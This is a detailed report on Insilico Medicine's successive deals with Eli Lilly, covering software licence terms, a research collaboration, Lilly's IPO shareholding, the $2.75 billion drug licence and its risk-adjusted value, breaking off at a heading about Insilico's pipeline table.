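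The $1.0 million listed for Customer A is twice the maximum annual fee for installed software at the time, and more than the hosted and installed maximums combined. If Customer A is Lilly, then Lilly must have paid for more than one year, held more than one contract or agreed a price outside the usual range. It would also have provided about 30% of Insilico's software revenue for 2023.

Customer A then dropped out of the top five in 2024, when the fifth-largest customer accounted for only $651,000. It may have bought a two-year licence for installed software at $500,000 a year. Under accounting rules, suppliers can generally record revenue from installed software when the customer receives it, but they spread revenue from a hosted subscription over the term. Such a licence would explain both the $1.0 million in 2023 and the drop in 2024, but this is a guess, and the figures would also fit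 a customer that spent less in the second year.

Customer A also had 60 days to pay instead of the standard 30. Because it negotiated at least that term, its other terms may not apply to Lilly.

| Term | Insilico's usual contract | Lilly's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic right | The customer runs the programs on its own projects | The same |
| Ownership of the software | Insilico | Almost certainly Insilico |
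| Ownership of new molecules | Not stated, but normally the customer | Probably Lilly |
| Exclusive use | No | No |
| Programs covered | The customer chooses | Unknown |
| Hosted or installed | Either | Unknown |
| Insilico's view of the data | Probably depends on whether the software is hosted or installed | Unknown |
| Length | One year, renewable | Unknown |
| Price in early 2024 | Up to $150,000 a year hosted, $500,000 installed | Undisclosed; $1.0 million in 2023 revenue if Lilly is Customer A |

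Even without the contract, it is clear that Lilly did not have exclusive use of the software. Insilico kept selling the same programs to others, and had 153 subscription customers the year after Lilly signed.

### What Lilly gained

Depending on the programs the licence covered, Lilly's scientists could rank targets, generate molecules or score compounds that Lilly already had, and they decided what to work on. They could also test the software easily, for instance by using Chemistry42 to generate molecules against a target that Lilly's chemists had already spent years on, then comparing the results with what the chemists had found. Neither company has said whether Lilly did this, or named a Lilly drug candidate that came from the software.

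Insilico has published little about how well the programs worked for other customers. One exception is a test of inClinico, the program that forecasts trial results. In 2019 a global drug company that Insilico doesn't name asked for predictions of seven outcomes in six of its own Phase II trials, and the program got five right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 23% of the time, so a customer could have learned little from the result.

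Lilly's license did not include help from Insilico's scientists, who numbered 289 in March 2024, or rights to the 15 drug candidates that Insilico then had in development. Lilly would have needed a separate contract for those rights, like the one Exelixis signed. Any rival with a subscription could use the same programs on the same target, so Lilly's advantage had to come from its own data and chemists.

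Lilly also bore the financial risk, as is normal with a software licence. Under its usual terms, Insilico would earn only its fee, even if a project led to a drug that sold for billions of dollars a year. This gave Insilico a reason to want a different kind of contract with its larger customers. In its May 2025 application, Insilico described drug licences and discovery partnerships as "major value drivers for the company", and six months later it had a discovery partnership with Lilly.

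## November and December 2025: a research collaboration and a shareholding

On 10 November 2025, Insilico announced a second agreement with Lilly, a research collaboration. Lilly's scientists had run the programs under the earlier software licence, but Insilico would now run them for Lilly and turn the best designs into tested molecules. Seven weeks later, Lilly became a small shareholder when Insilico listed in Hong Kong.

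### What each company agreed to do

Insilico Medicine said in the announcement that it would "generate, design, and optimize candidate compounds against targets defined under the agreement". Lilly contributes its knowledge of diseases and drug development. Neither company has said how many targets there are, which diseases they relate to or how long the research will last. WSGR, the law firm that advised Insilico, published a notice three days after the announcement that disclosed no further terms.

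The description doesn't include finding targets. Insilico's part starts once there is a target, so the work probably relies much more on Chemistry42 than on PandaOmics. It is also unclear who picks the targets. "Defined under the agreement" could mean a fixed list that both companies signed, or a right for Lilly to name targets later, as Sanofi can. Under the March 2026 agreement, Lilly selects them.

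Insilico has to know the target, whichever company chooses it, because it can't design a drug for a protein that Lilly won't name. The collaboration therefore gives Lilly less secrecy than installed software can. Insilico also develops its own drugs and had 61 drug discovery customers in the first half of 2025, so Lilly had good reason to ask for limits on Insilico's other work on the same targets. The companies haven't said whether the contract includes any such limits.

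### Why it isn't a "$100 million deal"

Insilico is eligible for "over $100 million" from Lilly, a sum that includes an upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties on sales. Only the upfront payment was certain, and its size is undisclosed. News reports often gave only the total, as in BioSpectrum Asia's *Insilico and Lilly enter $100 M research and licensing collaboration* (2025). Fierce Biotech called the total "biobucks", industry slang for deal values made up mostly of money that depends on success.

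Including royalties makes the number even less certain. A contract fixes the amount of each milestone payment, but royalties depend on future sales, so Insilico must have assumed some level of sales, which it hasn't published. If the royalty were 5% and a drug sold $400 million a year, Insilico would earn $20 million a year and reach $100 million in five years from royalties alone.

Insilico's other contracts give a rough idea of the upfront payment. *申請版本*, the Chinese version of its November 2025 listing application, gives the terms of several, including two licences to Stemline, a cancer drug company owned by Italy's Menarini Group. The totals below exclude royalties, and the Sanofi total covers only the first three targets.

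| Agreement | Upfront payment | Maximum total | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fosun, one cancer drug (2021) | $7.0m | $58m | 12% |
| Sanofi, three targets (2022) | $12.5m | $614m | 2% |
| Exelixis, ISM3091 (2023) | $80.0m | $955m | 8% |
| Stemline, ISM5043 (2023) | $12.0m | $506m | 2% |
| Stemline, a preclinical cancer drug (2024) | $20.0m | Over $550m | Under 4% |

If Lilly's upfront payment was also between 2% and 12% of the total, it came to roughly $2–12 million. This is only a guess, because Lilly's total includes royalties while the others don't, and the upfront percentage varies widely even among these five.

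Insilico's accounts don't settle the question. Insilico Medicine reported that its revenue from drug discovery rose from $3.1 million in 2024 to $25.0 million in 2025, but those totals combine all its partners. Insilico also sometimes records an upfront payment as revenue over more than one year, as it did with Sanofi's $12.5 million, recording $8.3 million in 2022 and $4.2 million in 2023. Some of Lilly's payment may therefore appear in the 2026 accounts, alongside revenue from the much larger March deal.

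The collaboration looks small compared with Sanofi's. Sanofi could owe up to $200.5 million in milestones for each target. Lilly's agreement refers to "targets," so its total must cover at least two. If that total is close to $100 million, Lilly would owe at most about $50 million per target, even with royalties included. Lilly may have wanted to try working with Insilico before committing more, or the contract may cover less of the research.

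### From design to handover

A contract like this pays for chemists to design molecules, make them, test them and use the results to design better ones, repeating the cycle many times. Lilly's research plan is confidential, so the steps below draw on Insilico's other contracts and on how the company usually works.

The partners first agree on a research plan for each target and on what a finished molecule must achieve. In its 2025 annual report, Insilico says it chooses preclinical candidates by weighing potency, selectivity, behaviour in the body, safety margin and how practical the molecule is to develop. The partners can write numerical thresholds for these qualities into a contract, such as a minimum potency, and payments may depend on meeting them.

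**Design.** Chemistry42 proposes thousands of structures, and chemists choose a small batch to make. The structures can differ widely in the first round, but later chemists usually compare close relatives, such as two molecules that differ by a single group of atoms. For these comparisons, Insilico's Alchemistry program simulates the change from one molecule to the other and estimates how much more tightly or loosely the new one would bind.

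**Synthesis.** Chemists need to know how to make each molecule. Retrosynthesis, another tool in Chemistry42, helps by working backwards from the finished structure to simpler compounds. Insilico has an automated laboratory, but it names outside research contractors, alongside labour, as the main cost of its discovery work for partners. Some of the work on Lilly's molecules may therefore be done in outside laboratories.

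Chemists normally run the quick, cheap tests first. They check whether a molecule blocks the target, then whether it works in cells, dissolves well and resists breakdown by liver enzymes. Researchers test only the best molecules in animals, measuring how much reaches the blood and how long it stays there.

**Redesign** aims to fix the faults found in the results, but fixing one often makes another worse. The invented project below gives an example. A lower IC50 means a more potent molecule, and the liver test measures how much of the molecule is left after 30 minutes with liver enzymes.

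| Round | Molecules made | IC50 of the best molecule | Left after liver test | Main fault to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 800 nM | 70% | Too weak |
| 2 | 30 | 40 nM | 15% | The liver destroys it too fast |
| 3 | 30 | 60 nM | 65% | It also blocks a related protein |
| 4 | 30 | 25 nM | 70% | None; ready for longer animal studies |

The second round made the molecule 20 times more potent but much less stable. The third round fixed the stability problem with a small loss of potency. Over the four rounds the team made 110 molecules, within the range of 60 to 200 that Insilico reports for its programs.

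Insilico faced a similar problem with CBLB, a protein that restrains the immune system and so interests cancer researchers. Earlier CBLB inhibitors had problems with absorption and metabolism. Insilico Medicine's *JMC Publication* (2025) reports that ISM3830, which the company named as a preclinical candidate in late November 2025, overcame these problems. The company had also developed CBLB inhibitors with a different core structure, including one that worked when taken by mouth. A second series is useful because a fault in a core structure can affect every molecule built on it.

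The partner eventually has to decide whether to take over a program. Under the Sanofi contract, Insilico sends a written report with supporting data on compounds that meet the agreed criteria. Sanofi can then do more research at its own expense before deciding whether to put a compound into clinical development. Fosun decides once there is a preclinical candidate. It pays $1.5 million to take over a program and may owe another $3.0 million in milestones.

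The supplier may still have work to do after that. When Insilico licensed ISM5043 to Stemline, it agreed to do some of the manufacturing and safety work, and Stemline agreed to repay half the cost, up to a limit. Insilico hasn't said when it hands over a molecule to Lilly, or whether Lilly repays any research costs. Insilico usually takes 12 to 18 months to produce a candidate, so a project that began when the companies announced the deal would produce one between November 2026 and May 2027.

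### What Lilly gained beyond the software

Lilly's biggest gain was access to Insilico's staff. Insilico's November 2025 application lists 247 research and development staff, 110 working on AI drug discovery and 137 on developing its drug candidates. Some had previously worked at Lilly. Part of this team could now work on Lilly's targets without Lilly taking its own chemists off other projects. But Lilly had to share the team with Insilico's other customers, and the number of people assigned to Lilly is unknown.

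This kind of work costs Insilico more to supply. Another customer can use existing software at little extra cost, but another research project needs more chemists and laboratory tests. Insilico Medicine's gross margin fell from 90.4% in 2024 to 81.5% in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to the larger share of discovery work.

Insilico's incentives also changed because most of its possible income from the collaboration depends on results, unlike a software fee. It therefore shares some of the risk.

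If Insilico earns a milestone payment for delivering a candidate, it has a reason to put forward a molecule that only just meets the criteria. Royalties reduce this incentive because they pay nothing unless the drug reaches the market, but that is many years away. Strict criteria and the partner's right to turn a molecule down offer more immediate protection. Sanofi has that right, and Lilly probably negotiated something similar.

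### Who owns the molecules

Ownership is less certain. In its November 2025 application, Insilico wrote that it doesn't have exclusive ownership of the intellectual property in drug candidates it discovers with partners, which would allow shared ownership. Its 2025 annual report describes a line of business in which Insilico works with other drug companies "without retaining any IP rights". If the Lilly collaboration is part of that business, Lilly owns the molecules outright.

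The announcement's title, however, seems to suggest that Insilico would own the molecules. It calls the deal a "research and licensing collaboration", and a company normally licenses something it owns. But the Sanofi contract is also a collaboration and licence agreement, and Sanofi owns the rights to the resulting molecules. The licence could cover something else Sanofi needs, such as Insilico's earlier inventions. Lilly very likely has the right to develop and sell any drug from the collaboration, since Insilico would earn royalties on the sales, but the public documents don't show who would hold the patents. The application's description of Insilico's major discovery partnerships covers Fosun and Sanofi but not Lilly.

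Insilico may get useful data from the collaboration as well as money. It says Pharma.AI learns from data from its "strategic collaborations". Results from failed molecules are useful because a model can learn from them what to avoid, and researchers publish them less often than successes. If Lilly's contract allows this, experiments that Lilly pays for could improve software that its competitors also license. A careful drug maker would restrict the use of its data, but Insilico hasn't said whether Lilly did.

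### The Hong Kong listing

Insilico had been trying to go public for more than four years, according to Bloomberg's *Insilico Medicine Is Said to Aim for HK IPO in Coming Weeks* (2025). It applied to list in Hong Kong in June 2023, March 2024 and May 2025, and each application lapsed, as The Bamboo Works reported. It applied again in November 2025, the month it announced the Lilly collaboration. Its revenue had fallen 54% in the first half of the year, to $27.5 million, so a new contract with one of the world's largest drug makers came at a good time. There is no evidence that the companies timed the deal for the listing.

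China's securities regulator approved the plan on 9 December, and trading began on 30 December. Insilico sold 94.7 million shares at HK$24.05 each and raised HK$2.28 billion, or about $293 million, before costs. Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025) calls the listing Hong Kong's largest in biotechnology that year. Cooley advised the banks that underwrote the offering.

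Lilly took part as a cornerstone investor, one that commits before a Hong Kong listing to buy a fixed amount of shares at the offer price. The investor agrees not to sell for a set period in return for a guaranteed allocation. The company can then show other investors that well-known investors have already agreed to buy.

The guarantee was valuable because shares were hard to get. Members of the public applied for 1,427 times the number of shares set aside for them, and only about 8% of the 221,926 applications succeeded, according to Insilico Medicine. Investors in the international part of the offering asked for about 26 times the shares available.

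Fifteen cornerstone investors committed a total of $115 million and took 39% of the shares on offer. The official results list 16 names because two of them belong to the Chinese fund manager Fullgoal. Lilly and the Chinese technology company Tencent put in $5 million each, while Oaktree, Schroders, Temasek and UBS Asset Management put in $15 million each, according to Pandaily's *AI Drug Discovery Pioneer InSilico Medicine Launches Hong Kong IPO*.

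In December 2025, 15 investors paid $115 million for new shares, and Lilly contributed about 4% of that money. This investment was separate from the March 2026 licence, under which Lilly alone was to pay $115 million upfront for rights to drugs and research.

Pandaily reported that this was Lilly's first cornerstone investment in a biotechnology listing, and Insilico's chairman later described it as Lilly's first in any healthcare company. Both claims cover only cornerstone investments, so Lilly may have bought shares in biotechnology companies in other ways before.

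### How much Lilly owned, and what it could do with it

At the listing, Lilly held 0.29% of Insilico's 557,418,500 shares. Its stake soon fell to 0.28%, because the underwriters used their full option to make Insilico issue 14,203,500 more shares at the offer price. Lilly could also have asked for shares in the general part of the international offering. Thirteen of the 15 cornerstone investors, or companies close to them, received extra shares that way, but Lilly and Oaktree did not.

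The official results identify Lilly as a customer of Insilico, confirm that it was not previously a shareholder, and list no special rights for it. The Hong Kong exchange normally allows a cornerstone investor no board seat and no benefit beyond guaranteed shares at the offer price. The list of eight directors in Insilico's 2025 annual report does not link any of them to Lilly.

Lilly was also unlikely to change a decision with its votes alone. Zhavoronkov held 7.64% of the company after the listing. Fosun, another of Insilico's research partners, held 1.88%, more than six times as much as Lilly.

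There is no sign that the shares gave Lilly access to Insilico's software, scientists or drug candidates. An ordinary shareholder in a listed company sees the same reports as everyone else. Lilly's access came from its contracts and did not depend on owning shares.

The shares gave Lilly a small interest in Insilico's success. If the price doubled, Lilly would gain about $5 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. The investment makes more sense as a show of support for a supplier, though Lilly may simply have expected the price to rise.

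Lilly agreed not to sell its shares until after 29 June 2026, six months after the listing. This restriction still applied when it signed the much larger deal in March, so it couldn't immediately profit from any effect of that news on the share price. Hong Kong generally requires investors to report their holdings only once they reach 5%, so Lilly could have sold its shares after June without announcing it.

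## March 2026: the exclusive worldwide licence and the $2.75 billion figure

Insilico announced its largest agreement with Lilly on 29 March 2026, three months after Lilly became a shareholder. Lilly receives an exclusive worldwide licence to develop, make and sell certain oral drugs still in preclinical development. The companies will also do research together on several targets that Lilly selects. Insilico is eligible for $115 million upfront and for milestone payments that could bring the total to about $2.75 billion, plus tiered royalties (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company described these terms in three short paragraphs of a stock exchange filing and did not publish the contract.

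### Existing drugs and new research

The licence covers molecules that Insilico had already designed, for targets it had already chosen. Lilly could therefore study their test results before deciding whether to sign. Under the November 2025 collaboration, by contrast, Lilly agreed to pay for molecules that Insilico had yet to design.

It is less clear how far along the licensed drugs were. Insilico Medicine's pipeline chart uses "preclinical" for every stage before Phase I, including the early search for a target, so some of the drugs may have been preclinical candidates ready for safety studies, while others may still have needed work from chemists.

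The joint research resembles the November collaboration, but Insilico has now said who selects the targets. Neither company has said whether the new programs add to the November ones or replace them.

| | Licence | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| What existed at signing | Molecules designed by Insilico | Perhaps only a target |
| Who chooses the target | Insilico, before the deal | Lilly |
| Lilly's stated rights | Exclusive and worldwide, to develop, make and sell | Not stated |
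| Number of programs | Undisclosed | "Multiple" |
| Share of the $115 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Lilly can almost certainly obtain rights to the molecules the research produces, since it would otherwise be paying for drugs it couldn't sell. One common method is an option, which lets the partner wait for the results before deciding whether to take a licence. Lilly agreed to something like this in June 2026 with Abbisko Therapeutics, which will do early research on several targets chosen by Lilly. Hollan (2026), in *Eli Lilly and Abbisko Announce Drug Development Collaboration*, calls it an "option-to-license model". Insilico's contract may work the same way, but the announcement doesn't mention an option.

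### What the licence gives and withholds

"Exclusive" means that Insilico can't license the same rights to another company, and normally it can't develop the drugs for those uses itself. Lilly needs this protection because it must pay for long, expensive trials, and a rival with the same molecule could take much of the reward. A licence isn't a sale, so Insilico may keep the patents. It could also design a different molecule for the same target unless the contract forbids it.

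The risk for Insilico is that Lilly loses interest in a drug and leaves it undeveloped. On Insilico Medicine's (2026) interim results call, Zhavoronkov said a medium-sized buyer is sometimes a better choice than a large one with 100 programs, which might take a drug to Phase II and then give it low priority. Insilico hasn't said whether Lilly had to promise "commercially reasonable efforts", as Exelixis did, or whether the rights return if Lilly stops work.

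The worldwide licence gives Lilly broader rights than Insilico has sold in some other deals. TaiGen Biotechnology holds rights to the anaemia drug ISM4808 only in Greater China, and Hygtia Therapeutics and Insilico each hold half of the worldwide rights to the Parkinson's disease drug ISM8969. Lilly doesn't have to share rights to its licensed drugs in these ways, so it can plan trials across several countries, decide where to apply for approval first, and set prices without a partner that controls another market.

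The phrase "for certain indications", meaning the diseases or conditions a drug is meant to treat, is harder to interpret. It may limit Lilly's rights to certain diseases and leave Insilico free to use the same molecules for others. Or it may only describe what Insilico was developing the drugs for, in which case Lilly could have the rights to every use. Reuters' *Insilico Medicine secures $2.75 billion drug collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026) uses "for selected disease areas", which is ambiguous in the same way.

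Whether Lilly's rights cover every disease or only some could make a difference of billions of dollars. A company with rights to Lilly's tirzepatide for diabetes alone, for example, would have missed the obesity market. The companies haven't named the drugs in the March deal, but Zhang reports in *Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine signs AI drug development deal with Eli Lilly* that Zhavoronkov said some "multi-disease drugs may have been part of this deal". If Lilly's rights cover only some diseases, Insilico may still own valuable uses of the same molecules.

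Dividing a molecule's uses between two companies carries risks, though. Doctors might prescribe whichever version is cheaper, and a serious side effect in one company's trial could halt the other's. Lilly therefore had good reason to ask for the rights to every use, or at least for the first chance to buy the remaining ones.

### The exclusivity covers drugs, not Pharma.AI

The exclusive licence covers certain drug candidates, not Pharma.AI, which Insilico contributes to the joint research as it does for other partners. Some news reports emphasized the AI more than the drugs, so readers could easily think Lilly had gained exclusive rights to the AI too. BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* (2026) describes Lilly as paying to "use the biotech's machine learning platforms for oral drugs", and Fierce Biotech wrote that the deal would increase Lilly's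 access to Insilico's "AI engine".

Insilico Medicine kept selling subscriptions to all four parts of Pharma.AI in the first half of 2026 and used the platform in new research deals with other drug companies after March. An exclusive licence to the platform would have prevented both.

The March announcement doesn't mention any right for Lilly to run Pharma.AI itself. Lilly negotiated a similar right in a November 2025 deal with Ailux, a subsidiary of the AI drug discovery company XtalPi, to develop antibodies that bind two targets at once. Under that deal, Lilly can obtain a licence to use Ailux's AI platform internally, according to Reuters' *XtalPi Subsidiary Ailux Announces Bispecific Antibody Collaboration with Lilly* (2025). Any right to run Pharma.AI would have to come from the 2023 software licence, if that is still in force, or from terms the companies haven't disclosed.

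### Why the companies made the deal

Zhavoronkov described the three agreements as a move "from tools to collaboration to assets". He said in *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* that this sequence showed growing confidence "not just in the platform, but in the output of the platform". In Insilico Medicine's press release, he said more about the science, particularly using AI to find targets that drive several diseases at once.

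He gave a more commercial reason on the interim results call. He called the market for drug discovery software "extremely tiny" and said AI models now change every few weeks, while drugs keep their value. He said Insilico's main business would now be discovering drugs with AI and licensing them out.

Insilico had revenue of $56 million in 2025 and spent about $81 million on research and development, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* (2026). Lilly's upfront payment is about twice that revenue and would cover roughly 17 months of research and development at the 2025 rate of spending.

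Speaking for Lilly, Andrew Adams called Insilico's AI "a powerful complement to Lilly's deep expertise in clinical development" and said it would help Lilly explore new mechanisms and find candidates faster. Zhavoronkov told CNBC that Lilly does better than Insilico in some areas of AI, as The Decoder's *Eli Lilly signs $2.75 billion deal with AI drug developer Insilico Medicine* reported, so weak AI doesn't seem to be why Lilly made the deal. Licensing existing molecules still saves Lilly time, because it can skip most or all of the 12 to 18 months that Insilico usually needs to produce a preclinical candidate.

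The three agreements may not have followed one another as neatly as Zhavoronkov's summary suggests. He told investors that a licensing deal usually takes six to nine months from first presenting a drug to closing the deal. If this one took that long, Lilly began looking at the drugs between late June and late September 2025, before it announced the research collaboration. By March, that collaboration was less than five months old, which is too short a time to produce a preclinical candidate at Insilico's usual pace. Lilly therefore probably licensed the drugs more because of the data on them, and perhaps its experience with the software, than because of results from the collaboration.

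### What makes up the $2.75 billion

The $115 million upfront payment is about 4% of the total. A buyer may not have to pay such a sum until certain closing conditions are met. Lilly licensed an Alzheimer's drug from the Swedish company AlzeCure in June 2026, and AlzeCure reported receiving the upfront payment about ten weeks later, in August, once both sides had met the conditions (Pinching, 2026, *Alzecure completes transaction with Lilly*). Insilico may also record its payment as revenue in stages, as it hands over the drugs.

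The other $2.635 billion depends on development, regulatory and sales milestones. As BioSpace noted, the companies didn't give a breakdown. In the Exelixis contract, sales milestones made up $775 million of the $875 million in possible milestone payments. If Lilly's contract has the same proportions, about $2.3 billion of its milestone money depends on sales of drugs that had not entered human trials when the companies announced the deal.

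According to Insilico Medicine, by the end of June 2026 it had realized $308 million, or about 3%, of the roughly $11 billion that its significant deals since 2021 could pay. Most of that potential value comes from deals made in 2026.

Insilico's shares opened 15% higher on the first trading day after the announcement but closed up only 2.6%, at HK$58.70, according to Zhang.

### A risk-adjusted example

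To estimate what a deal like this is worth, analysts multiply each possible payment by the chance that it will fall due, then add the results to the upfront payment:

Risk-adjusted value = upfront payment + sum of (each milestone × its probability)

The contract's real inputs are secret, so the example below relies on these assumptions:

- The deal covers five drugs, all of them preclinical candidates, with equal milestones of up to $527 million each. The real number and the real split are undisclosed.
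- 70% of the candidates reach human trials. This is based on an industry failure rate of about 30% in the safety studies before trials, which Zhavoronkov took from a 2010 paper by Steven Paul.
- 50% of drugs that enter Phase I go on to Phase II, 30% of those go on to Phase III, and 60% of those succeed there. Regulators then approve 90%. These four rates are round numbers chosen for the example, not published averages.
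- An approved drug has a 25% chance of meeting all its sales goals, and otherwise earns no sales milestones.
- The size of each milestone is invented. Most of the money depends on sales, as it does in the Exelixis contract.

| Event | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Risk-adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial starts | $5m | 70% | $3.5m |
| Phase II starts | $12m | 35% | $4.2m |
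| Phase III starts | $30m | 10.5% | $3.2m |
| Approval | $80m | 5.7% | $4.5m |
| Sales goals met | $400m | 1.4% | $5.7m |
| Total for one drug | $527m | – | $21.1m |

Each chance is the product of the rates up to that point. The chance of approval is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 5.7%. Five drugs would bring in about $105 million in risk-adjusted milestones. With the $115 million upfront payment, the deal would be worth about $220 million, or 8% of the announced total. The upfront payment makes up just over half of the $220 million. If the drugs succeed or fail independently, the chance that regulators approve at least one is about one in four.

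More favourable assumptions raise the estimate, but it remains far below $2.75 billion. Zhavoronkov says none of Insilico's candidates has yet failed in the safety studies before human trials. If all five drugs passed those studies, the value would rise to about $265 million. If the safety-study success rate stayed at the original 70% but the Phase II rate doubled to 60%, the value would be about $287 million.

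The example also leaves out how long Insilico would wait for payment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an $80 million payment due in ten years is worth about $31 million today. If some of the five programs came from the joint research, their odds would also be lower because they would start at an earlier stage. Zhavoronkov puts the historical chance of getting from a new target to an approved drug at under 1%.

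The $2.75 billion excludes royalties, which would raise the deal's value to Insilico. Insilico reports royalty rates from the high single digits to the mid-teens for most of its deals, but hasn't disclosed Lilly's rate. If the rate is 10% and an approved drug sells an average of $500 million a year for ten years, Insilico would earn $500 million in royalties from that drug. With the example's average of 0.28 approvals across the five drugs, the royalties would have a risk-adjusted value of about $142 million before discounting, more than that of all the milestones combined.

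### How the deal compares with Lilly's others

Lilly has made many agreements with a small upfront payment and a large possible total. Its earlier deals with AI companies were mostly for research. In 2023, XtalPi, which combines AI with laboratory robots, announced a collaboration with Lilly to design a drug for one undisclosed target, worth up to $250 million in upfront and milestone payments combined. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, agreed to look for small molecules against several targets for Lilly. The headline total of $1.7 billion excludes the $45 million upfront payment, so the possible total is $1.745 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2024).

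The InnoCare deal of September 2026 is also for research. According to InnoCare's stock exchange filing, the Chinese drug maker will develop compounds for up to five targets and could receive about $3.25 billion in milestones. It could also receive up to $100 million in upfront and "near-term" payments combined, as pharmaphorum's *Lilly forges $3.35bn alliance with China's InnoCare* (2026) also reports. That figure can't be compared directly with Insilico's $115 million because it includes the near-term payments, some of which may depend on early results.

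Other deals are closer to Insilico's licence. Lilly is paying Haisco, a Chinese drug company, $87 million upfront to collaborate on five early-stage programs, with exclusive worldwide licences for Lilly to some of them, according to World Pharma Today. The AlzeCure agreement gives Lilly global rights to one Alzheimer's project, according to Pinching's *Alzecure enters collaboration and with Lilly for Alzheimer’s project* (2026). The largest of these deals is with Innovent, another Chinese company, which will develop cancer and immune treatments with Lilly. Bloomberg's *Lilly Inks Deal with Innovent to Speed Up Early Drug Development* (2026) reports payments of $350 million upfront and up to $8.5 billion in milestones.

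The totals in the table exclude royalties.

| Partner | What the deal covers | Upfront payment | Maximum total | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovent | New cancer and immune treatments; number undisclosed | $350m | $8.85bn | 4% |
| InnoCare | Research on up to five targets | Up to $100m, including near-term payments | $3.35bn | At most 3% |
| Haisco | Five early-stage programs | $87m | $3.05bn | 3% |
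| Insilico | Existing oral drugs and research; number undisclosed | $115m | $2.75bn | 4% |
| Isomorphic Labs | Research on several targets | $45m | $1.745bn | 3% |
| AlzeCure | One Alzheimer's project | $10m | Over $1bn | Under 1% |
| Ailux | Antibodies and an optional platform licence | Undisclosed | $345m | Unknown |
| XtalPi | Research on one target | Undisclosed | $250m | Unknown |

Insilico's upfront payment is the second largest among those stated separately. It is also at the high end as a share of the deal's total, which makes sense because Lilly was buying some drugs that already existed. But the share is only slightly higher than in the research deals. Isomorphic Labs received about 3% upfront without handing over any existing drugs.

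Lilly's price is hard to judge without knowing how many programs it licensed. Haisco's milestones average about $594 million per program, and InnoCare's average $650 million per target if Lilly uses all five. At those rates, Insilico's $2.635 billion would cover four or five programs. At the $200.5 million per target in Insilico's contract with Sanofi, it would cover 13. Lilly paid less than $9 million upfront per program if it got 13, compared with over $25 million if it got four.

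### Does the deal validate AI-designed drugs?

When asked, Zhavoronkov said the licence was "validation of both" Insilico's drugs and its platform, and that large drug companies were now betting on AI-generated drugs. Insilico Medicine makes a similar claim in its interim report. Two supporters quoted in *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* agree, but one co-founded a fund that invested early in Insilico and the other was an early member of its team. The investor, Garri Zmudze, said the deal "proves that AI-driven platforms can consistently translate science into commercial partnerships", but such partnerships can exist even if the drugs don't work.

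The deal is still useful evidence of the molecules' quality. Zhavoronkov said that 60 to more than 100 people usually examine a molecule and its data before a large company licenses it. Lilly has many chemists who could spot a poor design, and it had known Insilico's software since 2023. Its specialists probably found at least some of the molecules good enough to develop. A software subscription is much weaker evidence, because a customer can buy one just to try the programs.

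Insilico's record before human trials also counts in its favour. By July 2026, 13 of its candidates had clearance for human trials, and Zhavoronkov said none had failed in the safety studies that come first. If each had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of 13 passing in a row would be about 1%. Part of the explanation may be that Insilico usually runs 28-day studies in at least two species before it names a candidate, so it can drop toxic molecules that another company might name as candidates and later record as failures. Either way, Lilly would benefit from licensing molecules that had already passed these tests.

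None of this shows that the drugs help patients. Most of the uncertainty about a preclinical drug is about how it will work in people, and Lilly's specialists had no human data on these. They were judging whether the drugs were worth the price, and a drug with a 6% chance of approval can be worth buying if it would sell well. Lilly can afford many failed purchases, since the upfront payment was less than a day's revenue.

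The price doesn't show that Lilly valued the use of AI, either. Lilly agreed to similar terms with Haisco and bought early drugs from Innovent and AlzeCure, and none of these companies is known mainly for AI. Pinching reported that AlzeCure's chief executive, Martin Jönsson, said Lilly's choice "confirms the quality of the research" at his company. If a licence from Lilly validates a method of discovery, these deals validate conventional methods as much as the Insilico deal validates AI.

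The deal is also better evidence about Insilico's chemistry than about its ability to find new targets. Insilico called the licensed drugs "potentially best-in-class", an industry term for a drug meant to improve on others that work in the same way. It counts only six of its 33 candidates as first-in-class, meaning the first to use a new target or mechanism, and Zhavoronkov says drug companies usually avoid new targets until a trial has shown that they work. If Lilly mostly licensed drugs for known targets, it was betting that Chemistry42 and Insilico's chemists had designed better molecules, and it took little risk on PandaOmics's choice of targets.

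Lilly's view of Insilico isn't fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Adams, who praised Insilico in the March announcement, chairs its new "Longevity Board". It is unclear whether he already held that role when Lilly made the deal. Lilly also owned shares in Insilico, though probably too few to affect its decision. pharmaphorum, citing the Financial Times, called Lilly a "major investor" through its Asian venture capital arm, but Lilly's direct stake at the listing was only 0.29%, and it had held no shares before then. At the closing price after the announcement, that stake was worth about $12 million, roughly a tenth of what Lilly had agreed to pay upfront for the drugs and research.

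## Which drug candidates Lilly may have licensed

Lilly and Insilico haven't disclosed which drugs, or how many, the March 2026 licence covers. The best evidence is for a once-weekly pill that activates the GLP-1 receptor, a protein that Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound also activate. Insilico's documents show it has licensed out the worldwide rights to this pill, and Lilly is very probably the licensee. There is much less evidence about any other drugs in the deal.

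### Press reports and Zhavoronkov's answers

When the deal was announced, the Financial Times cited unnamed sources as saying that it included a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug that activates the GLP-1 receptor, according to pharmaphorum. Reuters said the newspaper had reported that Lilly would get exclusive rights to sell a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. Both accounts rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

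STAT's *AI drug developer Insilico Medicine and Lilly ink commercialization deal* reported that Insilico had recently changed the pipeline page on its website to show a GLP-1 candidate licensed to an undisclosed partner. Zhavoronkov wouldn't tell STAT which drugs Lilly had licensed, but said "nobody is better than them" in the disease areas involved. He also said of Mounjaro, which he takes, "I want to develop the next one."

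In *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, the interviewer asked directly about GLP-1. The interviewee declined to discuss specific drugs, but said public reporting suggested that a GLP-1 program might be part of the deal. His answer adds little because he was only repeating what others had published, although he could have avoided mentioning the reports if they were wrong.

### What changed in Insilico's pipeline table

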